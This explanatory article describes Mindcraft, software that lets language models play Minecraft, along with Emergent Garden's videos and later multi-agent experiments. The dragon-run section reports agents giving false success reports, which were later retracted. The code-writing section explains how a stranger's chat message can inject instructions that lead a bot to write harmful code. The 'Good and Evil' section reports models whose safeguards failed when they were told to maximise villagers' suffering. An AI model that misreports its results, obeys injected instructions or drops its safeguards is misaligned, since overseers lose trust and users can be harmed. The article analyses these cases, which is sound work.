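# Mindcraft and the Emergent Garden videos of AI agents in Minecraft

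## What is Mindcraft, and how does it let a language model play Minecraft?

Mindcraft is open-source software that lets a language model control a character in the video game Minecraft. A language model is an AI system that produces text, including computer code, in reply to text; ChatGPT runs on one. Minecraft's world is made of cubes of materials such as earth, stone, wood and ore, which players dig up, combine into tools and furniture, and stack into buildings. In survival mode, materials are scarce, and hunger, falls and monsters can kill the character. Creative mode removes the danger and supplies unlimited blocks. Neither mode requires players to pursue a particular goal, which is part of why AI researchers like the game.

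Kolby Nottingham and Max Robinson began Mindcraft in 2023. They then spelled it *MINDcraft* and described it as offering agents for "cooperation, competition, and creativity in Minecraft" (Nottingham and Robinson, 2023). An agent here is a language model run in a loop, so that it acts, sees the result and acts again. The software is free to download. It works with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and about a dozen other providers, who may charge for their use, and with smaller models that run on the player's own computer.

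Robinson runs the YouTube channel Emergent Garden, which made Mindcraft widely known. The channel previously covered artificial life, meaning computer simulations of living processes, and especially Robinson's own 2020 simulator, the Life Engine. Emergent Garden's *How the Life Engine works* (2021) presents a grid on which small organisms, built from a few types of cell, eat, reproduce, mutate and compete. In the simulator's README (its introductory page), Robinson stresses that the program never selects the fittest organisms for some task, and that whatever survives and out-breeds its neighbours spreads. The channel's first Mindcraft video, *Playing Minecraft with ChatGPT* (February 2024), introduced a bot called Andy, a Minecraft character controlled by software instead of a person.

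For about its first two years, Mindcraft was mainly a toy. In April 2025, White, Nottingham and colleagues turned it into a research platform and published MineCollab, a set of cooperation tests built on it, in *Collaborating Action by Action*. Robinson is one of the paper's eight authors, most of whom work at the University of California, San Diego. The paper is also the fullest account of how the software works.

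### Key presses, code and commands

A program can play Minecraft at several levels of detail. Much of the earlier research used the lowest level, with actions such as "jump", "look up" and "use". This is close to how a person plays, but White and colleagues point out that AI systems needed extensive special training to do anything useful this way.

PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer*, an open-source library for the programming language JavaScript, works at a higher level. Programs can call its ready-made functions, and one add-on finds a path to a given player or set of coordinates and walks the character there. Language models write JavaScript well, so a model could in principle play by writing Mineflayer code for everything it does, but writing new code for even a trivial action could introduce a bug.

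Mindcraft adds a third level, a list of 47 commands that the model calls by name. Suppose a bot should give four oak logs to a player called randy. In Mineflayer code the model would have to find the nearest player of that name, travel there, pick out the oak logs in the bot's inventory and drop four of them. In Mindcraft it writes one line:

`!givePlayer("randy", "oak log", 4)`

Code that the developers wrote in advance does the rest, such as working out how to walk around a tree, and returns the result to the model as text. When one bot gives items to another, the model decides which item to give, how many, and to whom. In one test run printed by White and colleagues, the returned text showed that the bot had reached its partner and dropped a gold nugget, and that the partner had received it. In another, the bot dropped four oak planks, and the text showed that the partner never received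 them.

Some commands only fetch information. `!inventory` lists what the bot is carrying, `!nearbyBlocks` lists the blocks around it, and `!craftable` lists what it can make. Others, such as `!collectBlocks`, `!smeltItem`, `!attack` and `!goToBed`, make the bot act in the world. A few handle supporting tasks, such as `!rememberHere`, which saves a location under a name. Human players can type the same commands into the game's chat, as Robinson shows in the first video.

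### One turn of a bot

A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, memory, commands and feedback. Mindcraft's scaffold is easiest to understand through a real exchange. Lemonade's *Mindcraft*, a guide from the makers of a program for running language models locally, includes the complete text that Mindcraft sent to a small model during the first minutes of a game.

When a player called Transpier types "come here", Mindcraft builds a long prompt around those words and sends it to the model. The prompt begins with standing instructions about who the bot is and how it should behave. It then gives the bot's statistics (position, health, hunger, weather, time of day and nearby players), followed by its inventory, a manual of every command, a few examples of good replies, and the recent conversation. In longer sessions, the prompt also includes a summary of what happened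 earlier, because the model retains nothing from one call to the next. When White and colleagues removed this summary, one Llama model's success rate on crafting tasks fell from 36% to 12%. The first request in Lemonade's log asks the bot only to say hello and give its name, but the full prompt is 2,036 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models read text).

The model outputs "On my way!" followed by `!goToPlayer("Transpier", 3)`, where the 3 sets how close the bot should get. Mindcraft extracts the command, runs it through Mineflayer, and adds the result to the conversation as a line of text. In this case the result is that the bot has teleported to Transpier, because someone had turned on a cheat setting. Normally the bot walks. Mindcraft then calls the model again, which can output another command or only a chat message.

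Mindcraft keeps a stock of examples and adds those most similar to the current conversation to the prompt. It usually finds them by turning each text into a list of numbers (an embedding) and comparing the lists. After "come here" appeared in Lemonade's conversation, the prompt contained an example in which another player says "come here" and the bot replies "On my way!" with `!goToPlayer` and the number 3. The model's reply was identical except for the player's name. The standing instructions contain nearly the same line. For simple requests, much of the competence viewers see is therefore already in the prompt, and a small model only has to copy it. White and colleagues say they gave the models as much support as possible because they wanted to test cooperation rather than a model's grasp of Mineflayer's quirks.

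The bot mostly does not see the game. It is given the statistics and inventory, but has to issue a query for anything else, such as which blocks or animals are nearby. This keeps prompts shorter and less cluttered, but the bot can build something lopsided without detecting it. Emergent Garden's *Vision and Vibe Coding* (2025) introduced commands for looking at a player or a position, which send a screenshot to models that accept images. White and colleagues also tried visual input, though not rigorously, and their first impression was that it made no dramatic difference.

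Some of a bot's behaviour doesn't involve the language model. Mindcraft has "modes", automatic behaviours that constantly check the surroundings and react to them. They include self_preservation, self_defense, hunting, torch_placing and idle_staring, and a person or the model can switch each one on or off. Going by their names, a bot that fights back against a zombie or looks at a passer-by may just be running ordinary code.

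### Writing its own code

The fixed commands don't cover everything, and they are especially poor for building. The manual instructs the model to use `!placeHere` for single blocks and torches, not structures. For anything bigger, the model calls `!newAction` with a plain English description of the task, preferably a step-by-step plan. Mindcraft then sends the model a second prompt, which requests JavaScript and includes documentation for the functions the code may use. Mindcraft runs the code and returns the output. If something major went wrong, the model writes another version. Otherwise, it replies in ordinary language and the process ends. A user can assign the coding to a different model from the one that chats.

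`!newAction` gives a model much more freedom than the other commands, which only let it combine actions the developers anticipated. With `!newAction`, the model can write code, such as a loop that places the blocks of a castle.

It also means that text from a language model runs as a program on somebody's computer. The developers therefore ship Mindcraft with code-writing switched off, and a user must change a setting called `allow_insecure_coding` to turn it on. Mindcraft's README opens with a warning never to connect a bot to a public server with that setting on. The code runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep it away from the rest of the machine, but the developers say it is still vulnerable to injection attacks, in which a stranger's chat message leads the model to write harmful code. Chat messages go straight into the prompt, and the model cannot reliably distinguish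 its owner's instructions from a stranger's. The developers recommend adding a container, a further layer of isolation, but say that even this does not guarantee complete safety.

### Talking to other bots, and carrying on alone

Several bots can share a world, each with its own loop and memory. A bot starts a conversation with `!startConversation`, which takes the other bot's name and a first message. It ends the conversation with `!endConversation`. When a bot receives a message, it can answer, ignore it, do something else, or talk to a third bot.

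Only two bots can be in a conversation at once, so in larger groups they have to pass news from one bot to the next. In a four-bot cooking run from the paper, Bob tells Jill that the rabbit stew is ready, Jill then opens a conversation with Sally to ask about the golden apple, and so on until everything reaches Andy. No bot can message the whole group at once, which may be part of the reason when a team loses track of who holds an item such as sugar cane.

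Models also write faster than their characters dig, so two bots could exchange dozens of messages before either has dug up a block. The scaffold's conversation manager prevents this. If both bots are busy with an action, it pauses the conversation until they finish. If only one is busy, it slows the conversation down. When neither is busy, the bots talk freely.

Every turn described so far began with a message from outside, but the `!goal` command lets a bot guide its own play. It takes a written goal and makes Mindcraft prompt the model repeatedly to pursue it, with no person typing. The goal can be as definite as a recipe or as loose as an invitation to play. The manual that Lemonade logged also lists `!endGoal`, which the model should call when it has accomplished the goal. The same manual includes `!goal`, so a model can also set a goal for itself. A bot can work unattended through the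 night because Mindcraft keeps prompting the model for the next step, so this is not quite persistence in the human sense, though the model still chooses each response.

### What the prompt asks for

A bot's standing instructions shape its manner, and two versions have been published. The version White and colleagues used for their benchmark describes "a task-focused Minecraft bot", states the task, and calls for efficiency "while being human-like". The version in Lemonade's log opens differently, describing the model as "a playful Minecraft bot" that should act "as if you were a typical Minecraft player, rather than an AI". It ends with a request to take a deep breath and have fun, followed by a smiley.

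The playful version is very probably Mindcraft's default. The settings file in Lemonade's guide contains no instructions, so the wording must come from elsewhere in the software. The match is not perfect, because the bot in the log has a different name from the one in that file. Nearly the same sentences appear in one of the paper's cooking transcripts, addressed to a bot called Jill. Users can replace this wording in the bot's profile, the settings file that gives it a name, a model and prompts.

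Both versions tell the model to be brief, not to apologise constantly, not to make lists unless asked, and not to refuse requests. Both also tell it not to pretend to act. A language model may write "Sure, I've stopped" while the character keeps walking, because the words alone change nothing in the game. The prompt gives that sentence as an example of a mistake, along with the correct reply, which includes `!stop`. The manual entry for `!attackPlayer` adds, "Remember this is just a game and does not cause real life harm."

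These lines matter to any conclusion drawn from the bots' behavior. A bot that chats like a teenager on a server and goes along with any plan is following its instructions. If it attacks a player on request, it was given a prompt with instructions not to refuse and an assurance that nobody gets hurt. Models respond differently to the same text, so the prompt does not fully explain a bot's behavior, but it is the first thing to check.

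### Where the project stands

Two people founded Mindcraft, and its README now lists a development team of eight and 18 ways to connect a model. SourcePulse's *minecraft-mcp-server by yuniko-software*, a catalogue page for a similar program, gives Mindcraft's count as about 5,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to follow. The model is set in one line of a bot's profile, so users can usually switch an old bot to a newer model without changing anything else.

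Four members of that team also maintain a community edition, Mindcraft CE, which they call experimental and use for features that the main project has not adopted. By default it runs on their own model, Andy-4.1. According to Mindcraft CE's *mindcraft-ce*, the model is small enough for a home computer, accepts images, and took 42 hours to train on a single graphics card. The same page lists the original Mindcraft as supporting Minecraft up to version 1.21.6. In the community edition's development version, several specialised agents share the work of one bot. A "Brain" receives every message and passes it to a task agent or a dialogue agent, and the task agent can call another agent that writes code. The developers are also replacing the fixed commands with tools that are easier to add, and letting the model save useful pieces of its own code for reuse.

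## What happens in the Emergent Garden videos, and how do they present the bots?

Robinson has been making videos with this software since February 2024, using newer models each time and generally looser instructions. At first, Andy mostly did small jobs on request. A year later, Robinson was giving bots aims as broad as making life better for a village. With a broader aim, more of what viewers see comes from the model, so for each video it matters which parts Robinson asked for and which the bots added.

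### Andy the helper

*Playing Minecraft with ChatGPT* opens with a chapter called "Meet Andy", named after the bot that ChatGPT runs. In the video's description, Emergent Garden calls Andy "kind of an idiot, but occasionally smart". Robinson spends about five minutes showing what Andy can do. ChatGPT writes its own code to make a custom house or a complicated tunnel. In the survival session that Emergent Garden filmed on a private server, Robinson and Nottingham play alongside the bot, gathering materials, making tools and trying to stay alive.

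Viewers' comments describe some of what happens. Around the seven-minute mark, Andy announces an attack on a creeper, a monster that walks up to players and explodes. The creeper explodes and Andy drops out of the game, then rejoins and apologises. Later, Andy digs a hole to fight another creeper when it should be placing a bed. The survival chapter lasts only 70 seconds, while the chapter titled "Andy is an idiot" lasts more than three and a half minutes, so Robinson made little effort to hide the failures.

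Andy mostly acts on request in the video, but he fights without being asked. Robinson tells viewers that Andy "will defend himself from hostile mobs" (mobs are the game's creatures), and Andy then charges at zombies that haven't attacked yet. If self-defence was already one of Mindcraft's automatic modes, the model didn't decide to charge, even though Andy looks eager. The apology is better evidence of how the model itself behaves, although ChatGPT habitually apologised to all its users.

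### Which model builds best?

In a second 2024 video, Robinson had bots running on different models build things in creative mode. His description, quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *AI agents build various things in minecraft*, calls it "a test of their ability to code, create, follow instructions, and problem solve" and says the bots "build ruins in a false world". Premium Minecraft's *Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to build in Minecraft*, a 2024 list of building tools, ranked GPT first with Claude close behind, and said Google's Gemini struggled. A participant in the forum thread also thought Gemini was the worst. Another objected that creative mode made everything much easier, and that the bots would have a lot of trouble in survival mode.

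That objection is fair if the question is whether the bots can play Minecraft. Unlimited blocks help when comparing how well models turn a request into building code, because the results don't depend on whether a bot can find enough stone. The ranking is still only an impression from one informal video, and newer models have long since surpassed all the models it compared.

Claude soon became known as a builder, partly through other people's experiments. Tom's Guide's *Claude was given access to Minecraft and it built a mansion* describes one by Adonis Singh, who used Mindcraft with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The magazine found the domed mansion more creative than expected, though not good enough to win a design award.

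### Good and evil

Emergent Garden's *Good and Evil AI in Minecraft* (February 2025) runs for more than 40 minutes. The bots run on Claude 3.5, OpenAI's o1 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Robinson begins by describing large structures in ordinary language and letting the models design them. The models write JavaScript and use Minecraft's console commands, which change the world directly. One command can fill a whole region with stone, so a bot doesn't have to carry and place every block. The hard part is working out in text where each wall, arch and window belongs. Some of the results, including cathedrals, are spectacular.

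The bots also produce a lot of what Robinson calls "slop", a slang word for low-quality AI output. Claude produces the most. Without being asked to, the bots pile new material around and over the old, gradually ruining the earlier work. A likely reason is that they had no screenshots yet, so a model could write good code for a tower and run it on top of someone's garden. A bot that keeps receiving prompts to build also has little reason to stop when the site looks finished.

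Robinson then asks the bots that built cathedrals to build houses and villages that a Minecraft player could live in. This exposes gaps in their understanding of the game. Unlike a cathedral, which mainly has to impress from outside, a house needs a doorway the character can fit through, stairs that lead somewhere and enough light to keep monsters from appearing indoors. A model can get the outline of a house right and still miss any of these.

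About 24 minutes into the video, Robinson gives the models a starter village and tells them to maximise the benefit of its villagers, simple game-controlled characters that live in villages and trade with players. He asks the models to expand and improve the village and to create new villagers to live in it. The models have to work out for themselves what would benefit a villager. Robinson calls the result a utopia and treats the exercise as a small test of alignment, meaning whether an AI system does what people intend.

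About eight minutes later, Robinson reverses the task and tells the same models to maximise the villagers' suffering. They harm and destroy villagers with the same inventiveness they had used on the utopia. The safeguards their makers had trained into them fail quickly, and Robinson emphasises how little it takes to get past them.

The two experiments have the same form, and Robinson chose the aim in both. He therefore requested the cruelty, though the model had to come up with the particular methods. Misalignment usually means that an AI system pursues something other than what its users or makers intend. Here the bots did what their user wanted. If their makers had tried to prevent this, the models failed by not refusing, and that failure doesn't show what they would do with a village if left to themselves.

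Even the models' failure to refuse is hard to judge. Villagers are game characters, and players often mistreat them without hurting anyone. A model that goes along with the request may be treating it as fiction, or following Mindcraft's standing instruction not to refuse. The experiment does show that these models would put considerable skill into a cruel aim when the setting was a game and the user insisted, but it doesn't show how they would have answered the same request about real people.

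Robinson cites Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for dismissing warnings of AI catastrophe, and concludes that the effects of AI, like those of many powerful technologies before it, depend on how people use it. The villager experiments fit this view well, because the same tool produced opposite results when the user changed the instruction. The slop fits it much less well, because Robinson wanted good buildings and got a mess, even though no one had used Claude to ruin the earlier work. It is the clearest case in the video of bots doing something their user didn't want, and it probably came from clumsiness rather than a conflicting goal.

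### Letting the bots look

Two months later, in *Vision and Vibe Coding*, Robinson gave the bots screenshots of what they had made so they could check and correct it. The bots built things such as pixel art (pictures made of coloured blocks) and statues of creepers. The models were now Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek.

The screenshots were of limited help. A model that detects that a statue's head is crooked still has to translate a flat picture, taken from one angle, into three-dimensional coordinates and write code that moves the right blocks. White and colleagues suspect that models that accept images are trained on too little material that requires complex reasoning.

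The bots were more successful as programmers. Robinson used them for "vibe coding", which means describing what you want in general terms and leaving the code to a model. He had them make animations, simulations and games out of Minecraft blocks, with code that keeps changing the blocks while it runs. He presented this as a glimpse of how creative programming might work in future. The bots' independence here was real but narrow, since they made many technical choices to carry out his ideas.

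Robinson compared the models informally again and pointed to more formal efforts, including a Minecraft benchmark. This was probably MC-Bench, a building contest started by Adi Singh, an American high school senior who is very likely the Singh of the domed mansion. People vote for the better build before learning which model made it, as FavTutor explains. The site's March 2025 posts describe some models writing an elegant algorithm to place the blocks and others listing the blocks, as GPT-4.5 did for a unicorn. The Coding Love's *This site pits AIs against each other to build Minecraft models* reports that Claude 3.7 and 3.5 beat GPT-4.5. Blind voting removes the influence of brand names, one source of bias in Robinson's comparisons. But the voters judge by appearance, so they would reward the impressive cathedral and might not notice that the upstairs of the house can't be reached.

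### Groups of bots

Robinson's main videos about groups of bots show something more modest than an AI society. Emergent Garden's *Mindcraft Research Paper!* (May 2025) presents the MineCollab tests, in which several bots share out ingredients or parts of a building job to meet goals set by the researchers. The Minecraft "society" of 1,000 agents that made the news was a different project, by the startup Altera. Tom's Guide's *A company gave 1,000 AI agents access to Minecraft* describes agents there trading with gems as currency and priests bribing townsfolk, none of which happened in an Emergent Garden video.

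In July 2025 Robinson moved the group experiments outside Minecraft. Emergent Garden's *The Chaos of AI Agents* (2025) features Claude Code and Gemini CLI, agents that work through a computer's command line, a text window for typing instructions. They can edit files, install software and run programs, and Robinson kept them in controlled environments. They run in the same loop as Mindcraft's bots, but act on a computer instead of a game world. In one experiment an agent writes a program that draws a picture, looks at the picture, rewrites the program and continues without human intervention.

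Robinson then set several copies of Claude to work on a single large picture of a city. Each ran separately, and they communicated through shared files, such as plan.txt, and through the picture itself. They got in each other's way, and the slop problem returned with more builders, since every agent added to the same picture without a clear idea of how the whole should look. The agents also had trouble when he left them to explore freely.

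He contrasts this with the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has used for the AI he expects. Robinson's agents were nowhere near that, and the companies' fees and usage limits determined how long he could run them. His verdict applies to the agents of mid-2025 and to one way of organising them. A written plan and a shared picture gave them little help in coordinating, and a team of human painters with nothing else might have had trouble too.

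In Emergent Garden's *Emergent Complexity* (November 2025), Robinson explains the design preference behind these experiments. The video is about emergence, in which simple parts following simple rules produce something with properties that none of the parts has. He recommends hands-off design, in which you invent the building blocks and rules and then see what they produce, like designing Lego bricks rather than a finished Lego set. The drawback, he says, is that such systems misbehave in ways their designer didn't foresee, and controlling them too tightly destroys what made them interesting.

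This is in tension with the ending of *Good and Evil*. If the effects of AI depend on how people use it, the user is the person to watch. But good intentions won't be enough if complex systems can surprise even a careful designer. Robinson's footage contains both kinds of case, though most of the surprises are just messes.

### How the bots come to look like somebody

On screen, a Mindcraft bot looks a lot like a person playing. This is partly because Minecraft gives people and bots the same sort of body, and partly because of choices that Robinson and the other developers made.

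The first bot has a human name, Andy, and Robinson calls it "he". In Emergent Garden's *How to Play Minecraft with AI (mindcraft tutorial)* (2024), one of the bots is called Claude. That name is more misleading than "Andy" because it encourages viewers to credit or blame Anthropic's model for everything the character does, including behavior that comes from the profile or the automatic modes.

The bots also chat in the first person. When Andy apologises for getting blown up, the message reads like remorse, and several commenters found it touching. Mindcraft's later instructions tell models not to apologise constantly, perhaps because of bots like this one. If so, the developers changed what looked like Andy's character by editing the prompt.

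By May 2025 the Mindcraft team was using a mod, a small modification to the game, that shows each bot's chat in a speech bubble above its head. The bubbles make it easier to follow who is talking to whom when several bots are in a room, and they make the text look like speech. They show the chat message but not the long prompt that led to it, so a viewer who sees a bot announce a plan and carry it out can't tell whether the model generated the plan or the prompt supplied it.

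Editing probably adds to the impression. Andy's survival chapter lasts little more than a minute. Cutting a session that short leaves mostly the moments when something happens, so a bot that spends most of its time waiting for a reply or rerunning broken code can look decisive. Such editing is normal for entertainment, but it makes the videos a poor guide to how often a bot does something clever or stupid.

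The title *Good and Evil AI in Minecraft* also describes the AI as good and evil, whereas Robinson argues at the end of the video that those words apply to the people giving the orders.

He regularly warns viewers that Andy is an idiot, the builders make slop, the teams are chaotic and the whole project is expensive. Nearly all of these warnings are about competence, not about whether the bots have minds at all. Calling Andy an idiot may even make it seem more like a person, since people don't usually say that about software.

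## How well do such agents cooperate when it is measured?

White and colleagues ran the same kinds of MineCollab task many times and scored every attempt, so their results can show how often bots succeed in working together, which the videos cannot. The models they tested in early 2025 are now old. In October 2026, two other groups published experiments in which much newer models attempted far bigger tasks, with very different results.

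### Tasks that force bots to talk

Every MineCollab task needs at least two bots. In the cooking tasks, they start on a farm with crops, animals, a furnace and a chest of things that are hard to find, such as milk. They have to make a set menu, for example a cake and bread. Everything they need is nearby, so most of the difficulty is in dividing the work. A harder version called Hell's Kitchen splits the recipes between the bots. One bot may have to make the cake but only have the recipe for a baked potato, so it has to ask its partner for the cake recipe.

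The crafting tasks split the materials between the bots. If the goal is a bookshelf, one bot may start with books and the other with planks. The command `!getCraftingPlan` lists the steps, but in some tasks the researchers block it for one bot, which then depends on its partner to explain the steps.

In the construction tasks, two bots follow a blueprint for a building. One might have stone and the tools to work it, while the other has the wood for the roof. They get ten minutes, plus five more for each additional level of room complexity.

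Cooking and crafting tasks are scored all or nothing. The software checks whether the required items are in the right inventory, and a team that makes two of three required dishes scores zero. Construction tasks earn partial credit for the share of the blueprint that the bots complete.

The tasks seem to require communication. When the researchers stopped the bots from communicating, Llama 3.3 70B's success rate on a set of crafting tasks fell from 36% to zero.

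### The scores

These are the average scores for teams of two to five bots (two in construction), where 1 would be perfect:

| Model | Cooking | Crafting | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Claude was clearly the best of the three at cooking and crafting, but it still failed more than half of the crafting tasks and completed an average of about a third of each blueprint.

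A much smaller Llama model scored close to zero until White and colleagues trained it on successful runs by the 70B model. It then scored 0.28 on crafting, higher than both GPT-4o and the 70B model. The crafting data came from only 158 successful runs. Some of the low scores therefore probably reflect unfamiliarity with this kind of teamwork, which a modest number of examples could partly fix.

Larger teams did much worse in cooking and crafting, where success fell from as high as 90% with two bots to under 30% with five. The researchers couldn't afford to test larger construction teams on the commercial models. Extra bots can work in parallel, but the others must keep each one informed and share the furnace with it.

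The scoring could explain part of this drop, but not all of it. In the published examples, two bots make two dishes and three bots make three, so larger groups have more dishes that can go wrong. If a pair finishes both of its dishes 90% of the time, each dish succeeds about 95% of the time, and five such dishes would all succeed about 77% of the time. Most of the remaining drop plausibly comes from the difficulty of coordinating.

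White and colleagues' other main finding is that success fell by about 15 percentage points when one bot had to explain a plan to another ("as much as" 15% in the abstract, "over" 15% in the body). They conclude that communication was the main bottleneck.

The evidence for this is weaker than for the effect of team size. According to the paper's text, every model's score fell on both kinds of task, but the detailed results include exceptions. Llama's crafting score stayed flat at about 36%, and GPT-4o's cooking score rose from 58% to 83% when neither bot had the recipes it needed. The percentages fit groups of 12 and six tasks, so GPT-4o probably went from seven successes out of 12 to five out of six, which could easily be luck. Claude's fall from 92% to 67% would be from 11 out of 12 to four out of six. I wouldn't rely much on the figure of 15 points, though the transcripts contain many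 bad explanations.

### How the teams failed

White and colleagues often saw bots undo finished work, especially in long tasks with more to remember. In one construction run, a bot laid a layer of stone and the other bots destroyed all of it. Robinson's Claude bots had similarly spoiled their own buildings by adding more to them.

In a cooking run, Andy needs sugar cane for a cake and asks Jill for it, but Bob has it. Jill replies that Andy has it. Andy sends Jill to look for more, then searches too, but there is none left nearby. The team scores zero even though it had already collected all the ingredients.

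Other teams fail because one bot doesn't pass on what it knows. Two bots, Andy and Jill, have everything they need between them to make a campfire, but Jill has the coal and only Andy has the plan. Andy mentions the coal without asking for it, and Jill tries to make charcoal instead. In another run, Andy gives Jill a gold nugget towards a golden carrot. Jill thanks Andy and hands three nuggets back "so we both have some", although one bot needs all of them to make the carrot.

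The scaffold contributed to at least one failure. Two bots are trying to make a bookshelf, and between them they have the three books they need. But `!getCraftingPlan` counts only the inventory of the bot that calls it, so it reports that one bot, Andy, is missing sugar cane and rabbit hide, the raw materials for another book. The bots start gathering materials instead of pooling their books. A better model or a better command might prevent this mistake.

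White and colleagues also say that large groups of bots with various motivations show signs of forming "societies or cultures". They list this among Mindcraft's features as a subject for future research, but give no experiment, transcript or measurement to support it. Their largest scored team had five bots, which was too many for most of the models.

### Four agents defeat the dragon

Eighteen months later, a team of four agents defeated the Ender Dragon, Minecraft's final monster, which is the closest a player can come to finishing the game. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes the experiment, run at Google DeepMind, in which this was the agents' only objective. To reach the dragon, players have to make iron tools, open a portal to a dangerous region called the Nether, collect rare materials there, and use them to find and open a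 second portal.

The agents did this without Mindcraft. Each was a general-purpose coding agent that controlled its character by writing short JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, the library that Mindcraft is built on. The agents received no game strategy or ready-made commands like `!givePlayer`, but they did receive general instructions to check the result of each action, build reusable tools, record lessons in a shared memory and report honestly.

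The team took 27 hours and 14 minutes, wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times. At list prices the model calls cost about $520.

Nobody assigned the agents roles. Ten minutes in, janesick proposed a division of labour in the chat, and within a minute auratian proposed a different one. The agents soon settled into separate jobs. Gyldenia looked for food and supplies, bulicame dug for diamonds, janesick made tools and auratian prepared the portal to the Nether. The team lit the portal after an hour and 42 minutes.

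Some of the later teamwork is the kind that MineCollab's bots failed at. The MineCollab team lost track of one ingredient even though none of its bots had died. The later team needed twelve Eyes of Ender to open the second portal, and auratian drowned while carrying all of them. In Minecraft, a dead player's items lie on the ground for a few minutes and then vanish. Auratian and janesick each sent bulicame the exact location and the deadline, and bulicame collected all twelve with two and a half minutes left.

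The agents also corrected false reports. One of auratian's programs falsely reported a success, and auratian retracted it two minutes later. A second after burning to death, janesick reported returning with twelve blaze powder, and gyldenia pointed out the contradiction. Fixes also spread among the agents. Early on, gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting function, and all four agents wrote programs that include the fix, 655 in total.

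The agents were slower to understand the dragon, which killed them 69 times. It kept returning to full health because ten crystals on tall pillars were healing it, but auratian did not identify the cause until about 21 hours into the run. The agents then climbed stacks of dirt and destroyed the crystals by hand. Human players commonly know about the crystals before they reach the dragon, and the fact was probably in the model's training data too.

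Faldor and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their result. They report a single run, so it isn't clear how reliably the method works. The game was on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill. Mineflayer gave the agents information that human players don't have, including which blocks lie behind solid rock and what the dragon is about to do. The model already knew a great deal about Minecraft. More than a fifth of the programs ended in an error, and the server restarted six times.

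The run also doesn't show that killing the dragon required a team. Faldor and colleagues cite a community project in which a single Claude Opus 5 agent had killed it in September 2026, on Normal difficulty with 37 ready-made tools. They didn't run one Gemini agent alone for comparison, so the four may have been much faster than one or only slightly faster.

### Fifty agents run short of food

Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) reports a less successful experiment with a much larger group. Y Combinator, which funds startups, worked with Olam Labs, a company that builds test environments for AI developers. They released the results on October 30, according to Morooka's Japanese news article *50体のAIに『マインクラフト』で文明づくりさせたらどうなるか。“ビビリお役所仕事集団”が誕生した* (2026), whose title describes the agents as a timid bunch of bureaucrats.

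In the part called Civ50, 50 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol spent three hours in a survival world with the goal "Build a thriving civilization". The researchers wrote a new scaffold for them, built on Mineflayer and partly inspired by Mindcraft. The agents could send each other direct messages, save files on a shared computer and look each other up in a directory.

The agents stripped nearly all the trees within reach in the first 90 seconds. A hierarchy formed almost as fast. An agent called Ada was first in the directory, so the others asked Ada for approval, and Ada wrote the settlement's plan. Agents that need a coordinator but have no other way to pick one may well settle on the first name in a list, so it's hard to read this as a society choosing a leader.

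Then night fell and the monsters came out. Of the run's 34 deaths, 22 happened in the first 20 minutes. An agent that died came back to life straight away and lost only the items it was carrying, but the agents became much more cautious and dropped many of their plans. After the third night, Ada told the others in a memo to "Idle in lit closed shelters until assigned short productive tasks." In its own entry, Ada offered "stationary cooking and audit".

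The agents had little food. Ada's early plan lists six wheat plants. At three wheat per loaf, the first harvest would have made two loaves of bread for 50 agents. Another agent, Ines, kept a ration ledger and approved requests one at a time. An hour into the run, she granted an agent called Lorcan one cooked cod. According to 快科技's *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026), a short Chinese news report, four agents spent 11 minutes discussing who should be officially responsible for using bone meal, a fertiliser, on one wheat field.

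The group never secured a reliable supply of food. The headline of Tyson (2026), *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*, attributes the failure to "paralyzing bureaucracy". In Y Combinator's account, the agents used up the nearby wood, met the monsters unprepared, stopped exploring and had too few plants to feed everyone. The order of events suggests that these more ordinary problems caused the failure, since the paperwork came largely in response to them. The paperwork then probably made things worse by using up time.

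Some of the rules were sensible. Ada banned throwing food to someone in a crowd, where the wrong agent can pick it up, and told Ines not to count a meal as served until the recipient had eaten it. MineCollab's bots failed because they didn't keep this sort of record, though even perfect records don't produce food.

### Comparing the experiments

| | MineCollab | Dragon run | Civ50 |
|---|---|---|---|
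| Models | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Group size | 2 to 5 | 4 | 50 |
| Goal | Make set items or copy a blueprint | Defeat the Ender Dragon | "Build a thriving civilization" |
| Actions | Mindcraft's commands | The agents' own Mineflayer programs | Tools and scripts based on Mineflayer |
| Communication | Conversations between two bots | Group chat and shared notes | Direct messages and shared files |
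| Duration | Minutes per task | 27 hours | 3 hours |

The model, scaffold, goal and group size all changed together across these results, so they can't show whether agents learned to cooperate over time and then hit a limit somewhere between four and 50 agents.

The dragon run shows that language models can coordinate for long periods, contrary to one possible reading of MineCollab, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model. In Mindcraft, agents could share news in only one conversation at a time, while one message from gyldenia reached the whole team. The dragon team could also retry without limit, whereas a MineCollab team had a few minutes and sometimes only enough ingredients for one cake. And a capable agent can kill the dragon alone, so a breakdown in cooperation would slow the team without necessarily defeating it, while in MineCollab it usually meant a score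 of zero. Running Gemini 4 Argon on the original MineCollab tasks would separate the effect of the newer model from that of the easier conditions.

Civ50's goal of "thriving" has no exact criterion for success, unlike killing the dragon. Whether the agents are thriving is a matter of judgement, and an agent that stays indoors to save food may be trying to help.

The two groups talked and died at very different rates. Civ50's agents sent about 5,900 messages, or 39 per agent per hour. The dragon team sent 229, about two per agent per hour, though it also relied on shared notes. Its agents died roughly 25 times as often as Civ50's. In a game where dying does little lasting harm, a group that keeps trying and records what killed its members will tend to get further than one that stays inside. The dragon team also had a goal that required leaving shelter, which may be why it kept going out.

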